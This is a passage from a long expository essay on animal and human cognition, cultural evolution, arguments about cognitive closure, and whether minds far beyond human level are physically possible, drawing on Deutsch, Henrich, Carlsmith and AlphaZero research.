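Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests, succeeding on about two thirds of the trials. On the social tests, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the chimpanzees about half as often. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a special set of social skills for learning from other people, through which they acquire other cognitive skills, and that humans don't simply have more general intelligence.

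This supports the cultural explanation, but the result depends on the ages compared. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a child of that age would do far better than them on physical problems too. That could be because the child had learned from others how to solve them, or because the child's larger brain had finished more of its growth. Tests that stop at age two and a half can't show which explanation is right. The children also had the advantage of taking instructions from their own species.

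In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons scored much like the apes on the same tests, despite having far fewer cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. Either neurons matter less than the counts suggest, or the tests are too easy to separate these animals. *Reading wild minds* used a harder test, in which primates played simple competitive games against humans, and estimated from their choices how well each species anticipated its opponent. Species with larger brains did better, regardless of the size of their social groups, and there was still a gap between great apes and humans.

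In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002), Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using human signals, such as pointing, to find which of two cups hid food. Puppies with little experience of people could also do this, while wolves raised by people did worse than dogs. Hare and colleagues inferred that dogs evolved the skill while living with humans. When Juliane Bräuer and colleagues compared dogs and apes in 2006, dogs again did better with pointing, but apes did better when they had to infer where the food was from a physical clue, such as a rattling cup.

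Critics doubt that the pointing tests were fair. Apes often sat behind bars while dogs moved freely, and most of the apes had grown up in institutions rather than homes. Monique Udell and colleagues reported in 2008 that wolves with enough human contact could follow pointing at least as well as dogs. Still, dogs read human gestures at least fairly well with a twelfth as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, though they haven't used this skill to learn much else from us.

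### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. It claims that only humans can compare relations by the role each thing plays rather than by how it looks. For example, preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a bird looks nothing like a dog. Penn and colleagues think the same ability lets us reason about things nobody can see, such as beliefs and forces, and that it underlies human language, culture and logic.

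Other animals have passed tests of this ability, but possibly without having it. In a matching test, an animal that sees a sample pair of identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD. If the sample is a pair of different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Apes have passed versions of this test, and so have baboons and pigeons when each picture contained many objects. Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied the sample looks and picking the picture with about the same amount of variety.

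Information theory measures variety as entropy, in bits. A picture with 16 identical icons has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 different icons has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the two are easy to tell apart. With only two icons, the entropy is 0 for an identical pair and 1 bit for a different pair, a much smaller difference. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on the matching test with 16 icons, then cut the sample picture to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they were different. This would be expected if the baboons judged variety and the people judged sameness. Two baboons are a small sample, though pigeons also find pairs harder than large sets.

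*Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) reports that most of the replies to Penn and colleagues were hostile, and that several cited dolphins and birds that seemed to reason flexibly about relations. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly. Nobody knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and animals might do better if they had the same ones. Suddendorf (2008) agreed that there is a gap but doubted that one trait explains it. He added that the gap looks sharp partly because all our closest relatives are extinct.

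Newer studies have found more elements of human reasoning and language in apes. *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chimpanzees chose between two boxes after getting hints about which one held food. They switched when they got stronger evidence for the other box, and they took account of signs that an earlier hint was unreliable. *Extensive Compositionality in the Bonobo* (Mélissa Berthet and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 700 recordings of wild bonobos. It found pairs of calls in which one call changes the meaning of the other, roughly as "bad" does in "bad dancer", a kind of combination often thought to be unique to human language. But the bonobos' combinations are short, and nobody has seen bonobos use them to build an unlimited range of new messages, as humans do with sentences.

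If there is a threshold, then, apes are closer to it than Penn and colleagues suggested. Their view could still be right, because they accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps and describe the difference as a matter of how closely a brain approximates a system that manipulates symbols by rules. Small steps could still produce a large change in what an animal can do, just as water warms gradually and then boils.

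### Knowledge stored across generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans are not very good at surviving by their own wits, and describes explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers copied only part of the method and grew weaker even with full stomachs, and both died. They had normal human brains and several months to work on the problem, but they lacked a recipe that had taken many generations to develop.

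Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy made a similar point with a thought experiment. They imagined a child who survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, and thought that the child's cognitive skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues quote this thought experiment in order to reject it.

If knowledge accumulates in groups, it should also shrink when groups do. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They had no boomerangs or fishing hooks, for example. Excavations show that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but gave up both several thousand years ago, though nobody in this debate thinks their brains had changed.

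In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich explained these losses with a model of imperfect copying. Each learner in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

- α is how far a typical copy falls short, which is larger for harder skills.
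- β is how much the copies vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another.

A larger group has more chances to produce an unusually good copy, which everyone can then imitate. In a simple model of this process, average skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of people in the group, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. This takes about 620 people for a skill whose α is seven times β, and about 4,550 for a harder skill whose α is nine times β. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one.

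Researchers disagree about the Tasmanian case. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the sets of tools hunter-gatherers use depend more on their environment and its risks than on their numbers. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians had good reason to stop fishing, since seals and seabirds supplied more fat. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), also questioned whether people in small societies copy the best performer, as the model assumes. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the critics had misread the theory, which concerns how many people share ideas and not just how many live in one place.

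Better evidence comes from comparing many islands. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools in ten traditional societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The sample is small and some societies broke the pattern, but the overall trend fits Henrich's model.

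The case that culture matters holds even without the evidence from Tasmania. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but had no vaccines until 1796. A baby from 50,000 years ago would presumably grow up to be an ordinary citizen if raised today. Most of what humans can do and dogs can't has therefore appeared with little or no change in the brain.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on the step from ape to human

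AI forecasters draw different conclusions from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky uses it to estimate how much a mind gains from a better brain. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Since then, natural selection has roughly tripled the size of the human brain and changed its organization somewhat, and humans have become able to travel to the Moon. Natural selection keeps a mutation only if it helps right away. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, or had helped much less, progress should have stalled long before humans. Yudkowsky infers that the returns from improving the brain weren't falling steeply as humans evolved, and he sees no reason for them to start falling at exactly the human level.

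The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, attributes the human advantage to culture. Once our ancestors could copy one another reliably, useful discoveries outlived their discoverers and accumulated across a whole population, so no single change to the brain had to be very powerful. Hanson's estimates of economic growth support this, because growth accelerated greatly twice after hunting and gathering without a better brain. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he wrote that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era.

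But something has to explain why humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees mostly don't. Living among people isn't enough. The bonobo Kanzi grew up around humans who communicated with him through a keyboard of symbols. In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out 72% of them correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The girl went on to speak fluently, but Kanzi never did. If a modest change in the brain allowed humans to take part in culture, that change had an enormous effect, as Yudkowsky claims. Hanson can answer that the effect came from crossing a threshold, and that a still better brain needn't produce a similar effect again.

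Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are useless at science and technology because evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for technological ability. If it had selected for that ability all along, some much earlier ape might have been reasonably good at technology, and humans would look like one more step in a gradual series. AI developers do select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects their systems to improve more smoothly than the fossil record suggests.

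Yudkowsky usually replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either. Our ancestors had to make hand axes and outwit one another, and the ability to do physics came as a side effect. This is a good reason to think intelligence is general, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which is about how suddenly a more capable mind would arrive. Even if he is right that progress would be smooth, a long series of small steps could still lead to a mind far beyond ours.

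### How far the evidence decides

Culture explains much of what humans have achieved, but it can't fully explain the gap between humans and dogs. Dogs have lived with human culture for more than ten thousand years without learning to make a vaccine, while people who grew up without medicine could learn to make one. The difference must therefore lie in the brain, though it may largely be the ability to learn from others.

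It is harder to tell whether the difference is one of degree or a threshold. Chimpanzees have most of the cortical neurons one would expect of an animal between dogs and humans, but very little of the technology, which counts against the idea that ability simply rises with the number of neurons. A threshold would explain this, but so would a steady rise in the ability to copy others, if culture accumulates only once copying is good enough. The best test would be to see what *Homo erectus*, whose brain size was between an ape's and ours, could learn in a modern school. Its stone tools and skulls are poor evidence of what it could have learned.

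None of these findings covers minds above the human level. If ability has risen with the number of cortical neurons so far, it might keep rising or level off soon after the human count of 16 billion, and researchers don't agree that any animal has more. If humans crossed a threshold instead, it might have been the last one, but somebody who had seen only dogs and chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect language. The animal evidence makes a second jump conceivable but can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

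## Whether there could be thoughts no human can follow

A dog can't learn calculus, however slowly someone teaches it. If a mind could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, some ideas must be as far out of our reach as calculus is out of a dog's. David Deutsch argues that no such ideas exist. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Colin McGinn and Thomas Nagel think they probably do, because the human brain is a product of evolution with its own limits. A middle position is that only limited time and memory keep humans from understanding everything.

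### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch builds on a discovery Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one of these machines could do the work of any other if its tape held a description of the other machine. Modern computers are universal in this sense, so a phone with enough time and memory could run any program that a supercomputer can.

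The argument about minds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
2. A human with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step, so humans are universal too.
3. Understanding is a computation, because the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system.
4. Therefore a machine could be faster than a human and have more memory, but it could not understand anything that humans in principle cannot.

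The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can supply whatever speed or memory we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He argues that if we lacked something no tool could supply, part of the world would have no explanation, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

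The premise about computers is mathematically sound, but it assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer or brain has. One participant in the forum discussion objects that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can hold. Another answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This is true of storage, such as notebooks, but more storage doesn't increase how much a person can think about at once.

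People can also follow programs. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper. But at one step a second, without sleep, the clerk would need more than thirty years to do the billion steps that a phone does in about a second.

The premise that understanding is a computation is more controversial. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) objects that the brain's ability to compute doesn't prove that it is merely a computer. If understanding requires something other than computation, Deutsch's argument fails. But then a computer might not be able to understand anything, so the objection is of little use to anyone who expects a superintelligent machine.

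### Following the steps without understanding them

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that people can come to understand what a computation is about by carrying it out.

A dog makes a good test of this assumption. In 1996, the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only 22 rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, depending on the current state and symbol. A trainer could use toys on a long row of mats as the symbols and a coloured card as the state. A border collie named Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys, so a dog may be able to learn 22 rules. With enough mats and patience, the dog could carry out any computation, including one that solves calculus problems, without understanding any calculus. If following the rules were enough, dogs would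 be universal too, and the same argument would prove that no mind can be beyond a dog's.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a person who knows no Chinese but produces good replies in Chinese by following a rulebook. A common response is that the person and the book together understand Chinese, even though the person doesn't. That may be right, but it doesn't help Deutsch's argument, because the person still can't follow the conversation. Pencil and paper, by contrast, help a physicist because the important results end up back in the physicist's head, as one participant in the forum discussion notes.

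Deutsch can reply that his argument doesn't rest on computation alone, because he also thinks humans are universal explainers, able to invent and criticize explanations of anything that can be explained. A dog moving toys around would never ask what the procedure was for. This is a better argument, but nobody has proved that humans are universal explainers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about understanding neural networks, proposes a similar idea, which it calls Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important about the behaviour of any intelligence within some class. The paper presents this as a conjecture, offers no argument that it is true, and leaves the definition of the class to later work.

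The best evidence that humans can explain anything is the success of science. Humans have explained stars and atoms with brains that evolved for foraging, which few people would have predicted. But we would have the same successes even if there were many things we could never explain.

### Cognitive closure

The standard definition for the opposing view comes from McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property if it can never grasp that property through its ways of forming concepts. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, but might still be puzzled by things that atoms explain.

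Electrons aren't supernatural just because monkeys can't conceive of them. Likewise, something humans can't explain might have an ordinary explanation that another mind could understand. This undermines Deutsch's comparison between believing in such things and believing in the supernatural.

McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how brains produce consciousness. We can observe our experiences by introspection and our brains by experiment, but he argues that neither method will ever reveal the link between them. He admits that our long failure to find it is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we can't solve the problem conflict with his belief that it has a natural solution.

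Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between having a true theory and grasping it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is mostly that the problem of consciousness baffles people, which bears only on the intuitive grasp. Scientists could find the correct theory and still be baffled by it. Unlike a dog with electrons, they could test the theory and build things with it. Humans would be in the dog's position only if they could not reach the theory at all.

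Chomsky's *Reflections on Language* (1975) distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He thinks our abilities and our limits have the same source. Children learn a language from very little evidence because their minds consider only a narrow range of possible grammars, so a language outside that range would be very hard for them to learn. If our talent for science works the same way, it lets us find some theories quickly and keeps us from ever thinking of others. He often gives the example of a rat that can learn many routes through a maze, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

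The rat example shows that some minds have such limits. But people, unlike rats, can define new concepts and build on them. Someone who knows how to count and divide can learn what prime numbers are in a few minutes. Chomsky would need to show that this ability has a limit, and so far he has only made that plausible.

### Whether humans could detect their own limits

Nobody can give an example of a thought that no human can have, because giving the example would require having the thought. Some philosophers conclude that the idea of such a thought is empty. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we would have no grounds for calling something a language if we could not translate it into ours, and that it therefore makes no sense to speak of minds with concepts completely different from ours.

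In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues that there are probably truths humans could never understand. He compares us to people who never pass a mental age of nine. They can talk and know a great deal about the world, but they can't come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, a philosopher who suggested that some truths were beyond them all would be right, even if another dismissed the idea as meaningless because nobody could name such a truth.

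His example shows that the idea makes sense and that the lack of examples isn't evidence against it. It also creates a difficulty for Deutsch. Nine-year-olds use language, ask for explanations and can follow simple rules with pencil and paper, so they seem to be past any threshold that separates humans from animals. If they could still never understand Gödel's theorem, then being past the threshold isn't enough to understand everything. Deutsch could say that they lack only memory or speed, but then a lack of memory or speed would be enough to prevent a mind from understanding a theorem.

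Both sides of the debate face the problem that it is hard to see one's own limits. If there were something humans couldn't think of, we wouldn't know, so failing to find an exception doesn't confirm that we are universal explainers.

Indirect evidence is possible, though. Suppose a machine reliably answered some type of question and patiently explained its method, but even the most capable people never got better at new questions of that type. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a person who has learned a machine's concept predicts whether it applies to new examples. One failure could just mean that the machine taught poorly, but decades of failure with many machines and teaching methods would be good evidence of closure.

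### Explanations that are too long

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, defend the middle position. They compare a mind to a programming language such as Python, whose small set of basic operations can express any program. They think humans probably cannot gain more expressive power in principle, but that strong limits on resources matter a great deal in practice. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same distinction and concludes that a superintelligence would in practice be incomprehensible to unaided humans, even though its memory and speed would be finite.

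An explanation can be too long for one person to read in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over fifty years would get through about 2.2 billion words, and some proofs are already much longer. In 2016, Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a computer to answer a question about colouring the whole numbers red and blue, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. At six characters to a word, reading it would take about 15,000 lifetimes. Fifteen thousand people could divide it up, but each would know only a tiny part. They would need a short summary to see why the result was true, and such a summary may not exist.

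Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at a given moment, has a much lower limit, which most estimates put at about four items. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on several others. People did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. More paper wouldn't have helped, because the graphs were already in front of them and they had to consider all the variables together.

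People get around this limit by grouping. A chess master sees a castled king as one thing, while a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. Most education consists of building such groups, but grouping works only when the parts of a problem can be separated. If forty variables all affected one another and no grouping simplified them, a person could check each step of an explanation but never see why it worked. A mind that differed from ours only in having room for all forty might find the reason obvious.

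Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out thoughts that no human can follow, because it concerns what humans could do in principle, while Bostrom's quality superintelligence only has to surpass what they can do in practice. People might eventually extend their working memory with implants and come to understand what such a mind understands. But as someone points out in the forum discussion, they still couldn't explain it to anyone without implants.

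### Chess endings solved by tables

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can work out the best move and the outcome for every position. It starts with all the checkmates and works backwards, finding the positions that lead to them in one move, then the positions that lead to those, until it has covered every position. By 2012, a team in Moscow had made tables of these results for endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

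Grandmasters can't explain many of these wins. For hundreds of moves, the pieces seem to wander without getting closer to checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of 262 moves and thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

But there may be no explanation beyond the table itself, and so nothing that humans are failing to grasp. The computer built the table without using any deep idea about chess, by a method that any patient person can understand. A dog's position is different, because there is an explanation of vaccines and other minds use it. The tables would be better evidence for closure if a much smaller program could play these endings perfectly without searching ahead, since it would have to use some pattern that grandmasters had missed.

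People have also learned from the tables. In the late 1970s, grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer pioneer Ken Thompson's program with a queen against a rook. The program took its moves from a table, and its defence was so strange that Browne failed to win within the fifty moves allowed. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

### The four-colour theorem

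In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof supposes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of more than a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced by a smaller one, leaving a map that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest.

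Many mathematicians disliked the 1976 proof of the four color theorem because nobody could check all the cases by hand. Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the number of arrangements to 633 in 1997, which is still too many for most people to work through. In 2005, Georges Gonthier had a computer verify the whole argument from basic logic.

Any mathematician can follow the proof's strategy and check any single case, so the theorem isn't closed to humans in the way that electrons are closed to monkeys. It fits the middle position better, because people know that the theorem is true and how the proof works, but no one can hold all the cases in mind and see why four colours are always enough. Someone may still find a short proof that makes this clear. If no short proof exists, a mind with a far larger memory could still survey the whole argument.

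### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be detected in the activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

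They represented a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes for each position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

- z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line.
- z⁻ is its activity along a rejected line.
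- v is as sparse as possible, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

This gave them many candidates. To filter them, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version with new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts matched the patterns in human games as well as they matched those in AlphaZero's games.

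Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

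| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but such uneven results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but some or all of it may have come from learning to expect strange moves rather than from learning the concepts. There was no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero puzzles to test this.

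In one puzzle that illustrates these concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king's position, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. A strong player can follow all of this because each part is a familiar idea and only the combination is new.

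So humans can learn some of the knowledge that a superhuman program has and they lack. The experiment can't show whether they could learn all of it, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were teachable. The candidates they rejected aren't evidence that some concepts are beyond human understanding, because many were probably already familiar or applied to only one position.

Later work has tried to improve both the search for concepts and the teaching of them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to find more of the concepts that guide a program's plans. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, much as they have for new sciences. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved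 after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies.

All of these results come from board games, in which people can see every piece and know all the rules. A new chess concept is a new arrangement of things that grandmasters already understand. A dog that hears an explanation of vaccines lacks even the basic concepts, such as a germ, a cell or a future illness.

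## Arguments that minds far above the human level are possible

Even if there are ideas that no human can grasp, there may be nothing else that could grasp them either. A mind that could would have to be a physical object with a finite supply of energy, like a brain. Most people who think such minds are possible argue that nothing about the human brain suggests it is the most capable mind that can be made from matter.

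### The argument from the brain

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, sets this argument out step by step. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a similar one. Their shared reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
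3. Machines escape many of the constraints under which brains evolved, such as a small energy supply and a skull.
4. Therefore minds more capable than human ones are very likely possible.

No single person can do every job as well as the best person at it, which complicates the first premise. A brain might have room for the knowledge of only one career, in which case a machine that could do every job might have to be much larger than a brain. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. For each task, the population includes someone who can do it, and the task takes only that person's time.

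The second premise is false for some tasks. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a greater mind would gain little by choosing better from a lunch menu. AI Impacts thinks most tasks leave more room for improvement than these, but concedes it has not seen anyone carefully work out how much. Carlsmith is more confident and writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He cites differences in ability among people and between species, and machines that already beat people at arithmetic and games.

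Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, since if a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start one, it would have done so earlier. But people with brains as large as ours lived for about 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so the timing depended on more than intelligence.

The neuroscientist Michel Hofman calculated in 2001 that a primate brain would stop gaining from growth at two or three times the human size, because wiring would fill more and more of the brain and signals would take longer to cross it. If he is right, a brain with 31 times as many cortical neurons as ours, which is how many times more we have than dogs, would not work well. But his limit comes from the slowness and bulk of nerve fibres, so it needn't apply to a machine.

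The argument supports its conclusion well, but that conclusion is modest. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match humans on virtually all tasks and do substantially better on some. To conclude that a mind could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, we must also assume that there is at least that much room above the human level. The lack of a known limit doesn't show that there is. In 1600, someone who knew temperature only from the weather had no reason to think that either the coldest winter or the hottest summer was near a limit. Neither was, but temperatures can fall only to minus 273 degrees Celsius, while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million degrees.

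Something can be physically possible but still impossible to make. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall that repeats, drop for drop, the last ten minutes of Niagara Falls. Niagara has just done this, so it is possible, but nobody could make it happen again. AI Impacts thinks superhuman AI is easier to make because its builders would only need something that performs well, not an exact arrangement of matter.

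### The constraints on brains

Machines have large advantages over brains. The largest measured ones are in speed and numbers, while those most likely to improve the quality of thought are much harder to measure. The figures for signals below come from Carlsmith, who takes them from Bostrom.

| Constraint | Brain | Machine | What a machine gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | Many megawatts | Numbers, or greater size |
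| Skull | About 1.4 kilograms of tissue | A warehouse | Quality, if size helps |
| Birth | The head must fit through the pelvis | No equivalent | Quality, if size helps |
| Firing rate | A few hundred times a second at most | About 2 billion clock ticks a second | Speed |
| Signal speed | A few hundred metres a second at most | 300 million metres a second, with light | Speed, and greater size |
| Lifespan | Decades | No fixed limit | More knowledge in one mind |
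| Working memory | About four items | No known fixed limit | Quality |
| Copying | Some 25 years to train another expert | As long as it takes to copy a file | Numbers |

A computer chip's clock ticks about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, but the chip might need thousands of ticks to do the work of one neuron, so a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person. Even a thousandfold increase in speed would fit a year's thinking into about nine hours, though it would produce only the thoughts that a person could have had in that year.

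Signal speed also limits how large a thinking system can be if its parts must communicate quickly. At 100 metres a second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

Energy needs and childbirth both limited the size of the human brain as it evolved. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so our ancestors would have needed more food to support a larger one. Childbirth is a weaker constraint because it limits only the size of the head at birth, and the brain more than triples in size afterwards. A machine can be built larger than either limit allows, but a larger brain isn't necessarily a better one, since elephants have larger brains than humans.

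A scientist may spend thirty years learning and another thirty or forty working. A machine that kept learning for a thousand years could master many fields and notice connections that no single specialist would. Teams of specialists already find some of these connections by talking to one another, so a longer life would extend what humans do but might not take a mind beyond what humans can understand.

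Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of an AI includes everything the original has learned, while every human child starts from nothing. Identical copies can also pool what they learn afterwards by averaging the resulting changes to their internal numbers. A developer can alter a copy, test it and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain.

The clearest candidate for an improvement in quality is a working memory that can hold far more than four items at once. Today's language models can read several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note, but reading quickly is different from considering everything in the books together.

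Some constraints may have improved human thinking. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information that they have to pick out what matters. A machine that can exchange far more has less need to summarize and might never learn to do it well. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

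### Physical limits of computation

The laws of physics limit how much any machine can compute. A computer that adds 2 and 5 and keeps only the 7 has lost information, because 3 and 4 would have left the same result. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

k × T × ln 2 joules

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

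Carlsmith compared this figure with the brain's needs in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs between one and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second should be enough to do what the brain does. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He stresses that neuroscientists don't agree on any of this.

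Landauer's limit is between 100 and a million times higher than these estimates if each operation multiplies two 8-bit numbers with the methods that digital chips use. Such a multiplication erases about 500 bits, which puts the limit at about 10^19 multiplications a second. Any method would erase at least 8 bits. Dividing the limit in erased bits directly by the estimates gives a factor of between 70,000 and 700 million, which overstates the unused room because an arithmetic operation erases more than one bit.

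Even this isn't a firm upper limit, because a computer that kept its inputs could in theory calculate while erasing almost nothing. The estimate for the brain isn't a minimum either. In a shorter account, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough to build a new one. Studying the old bridge can't show the smallest number that would do, and the old bridge may not even be made of bricks.

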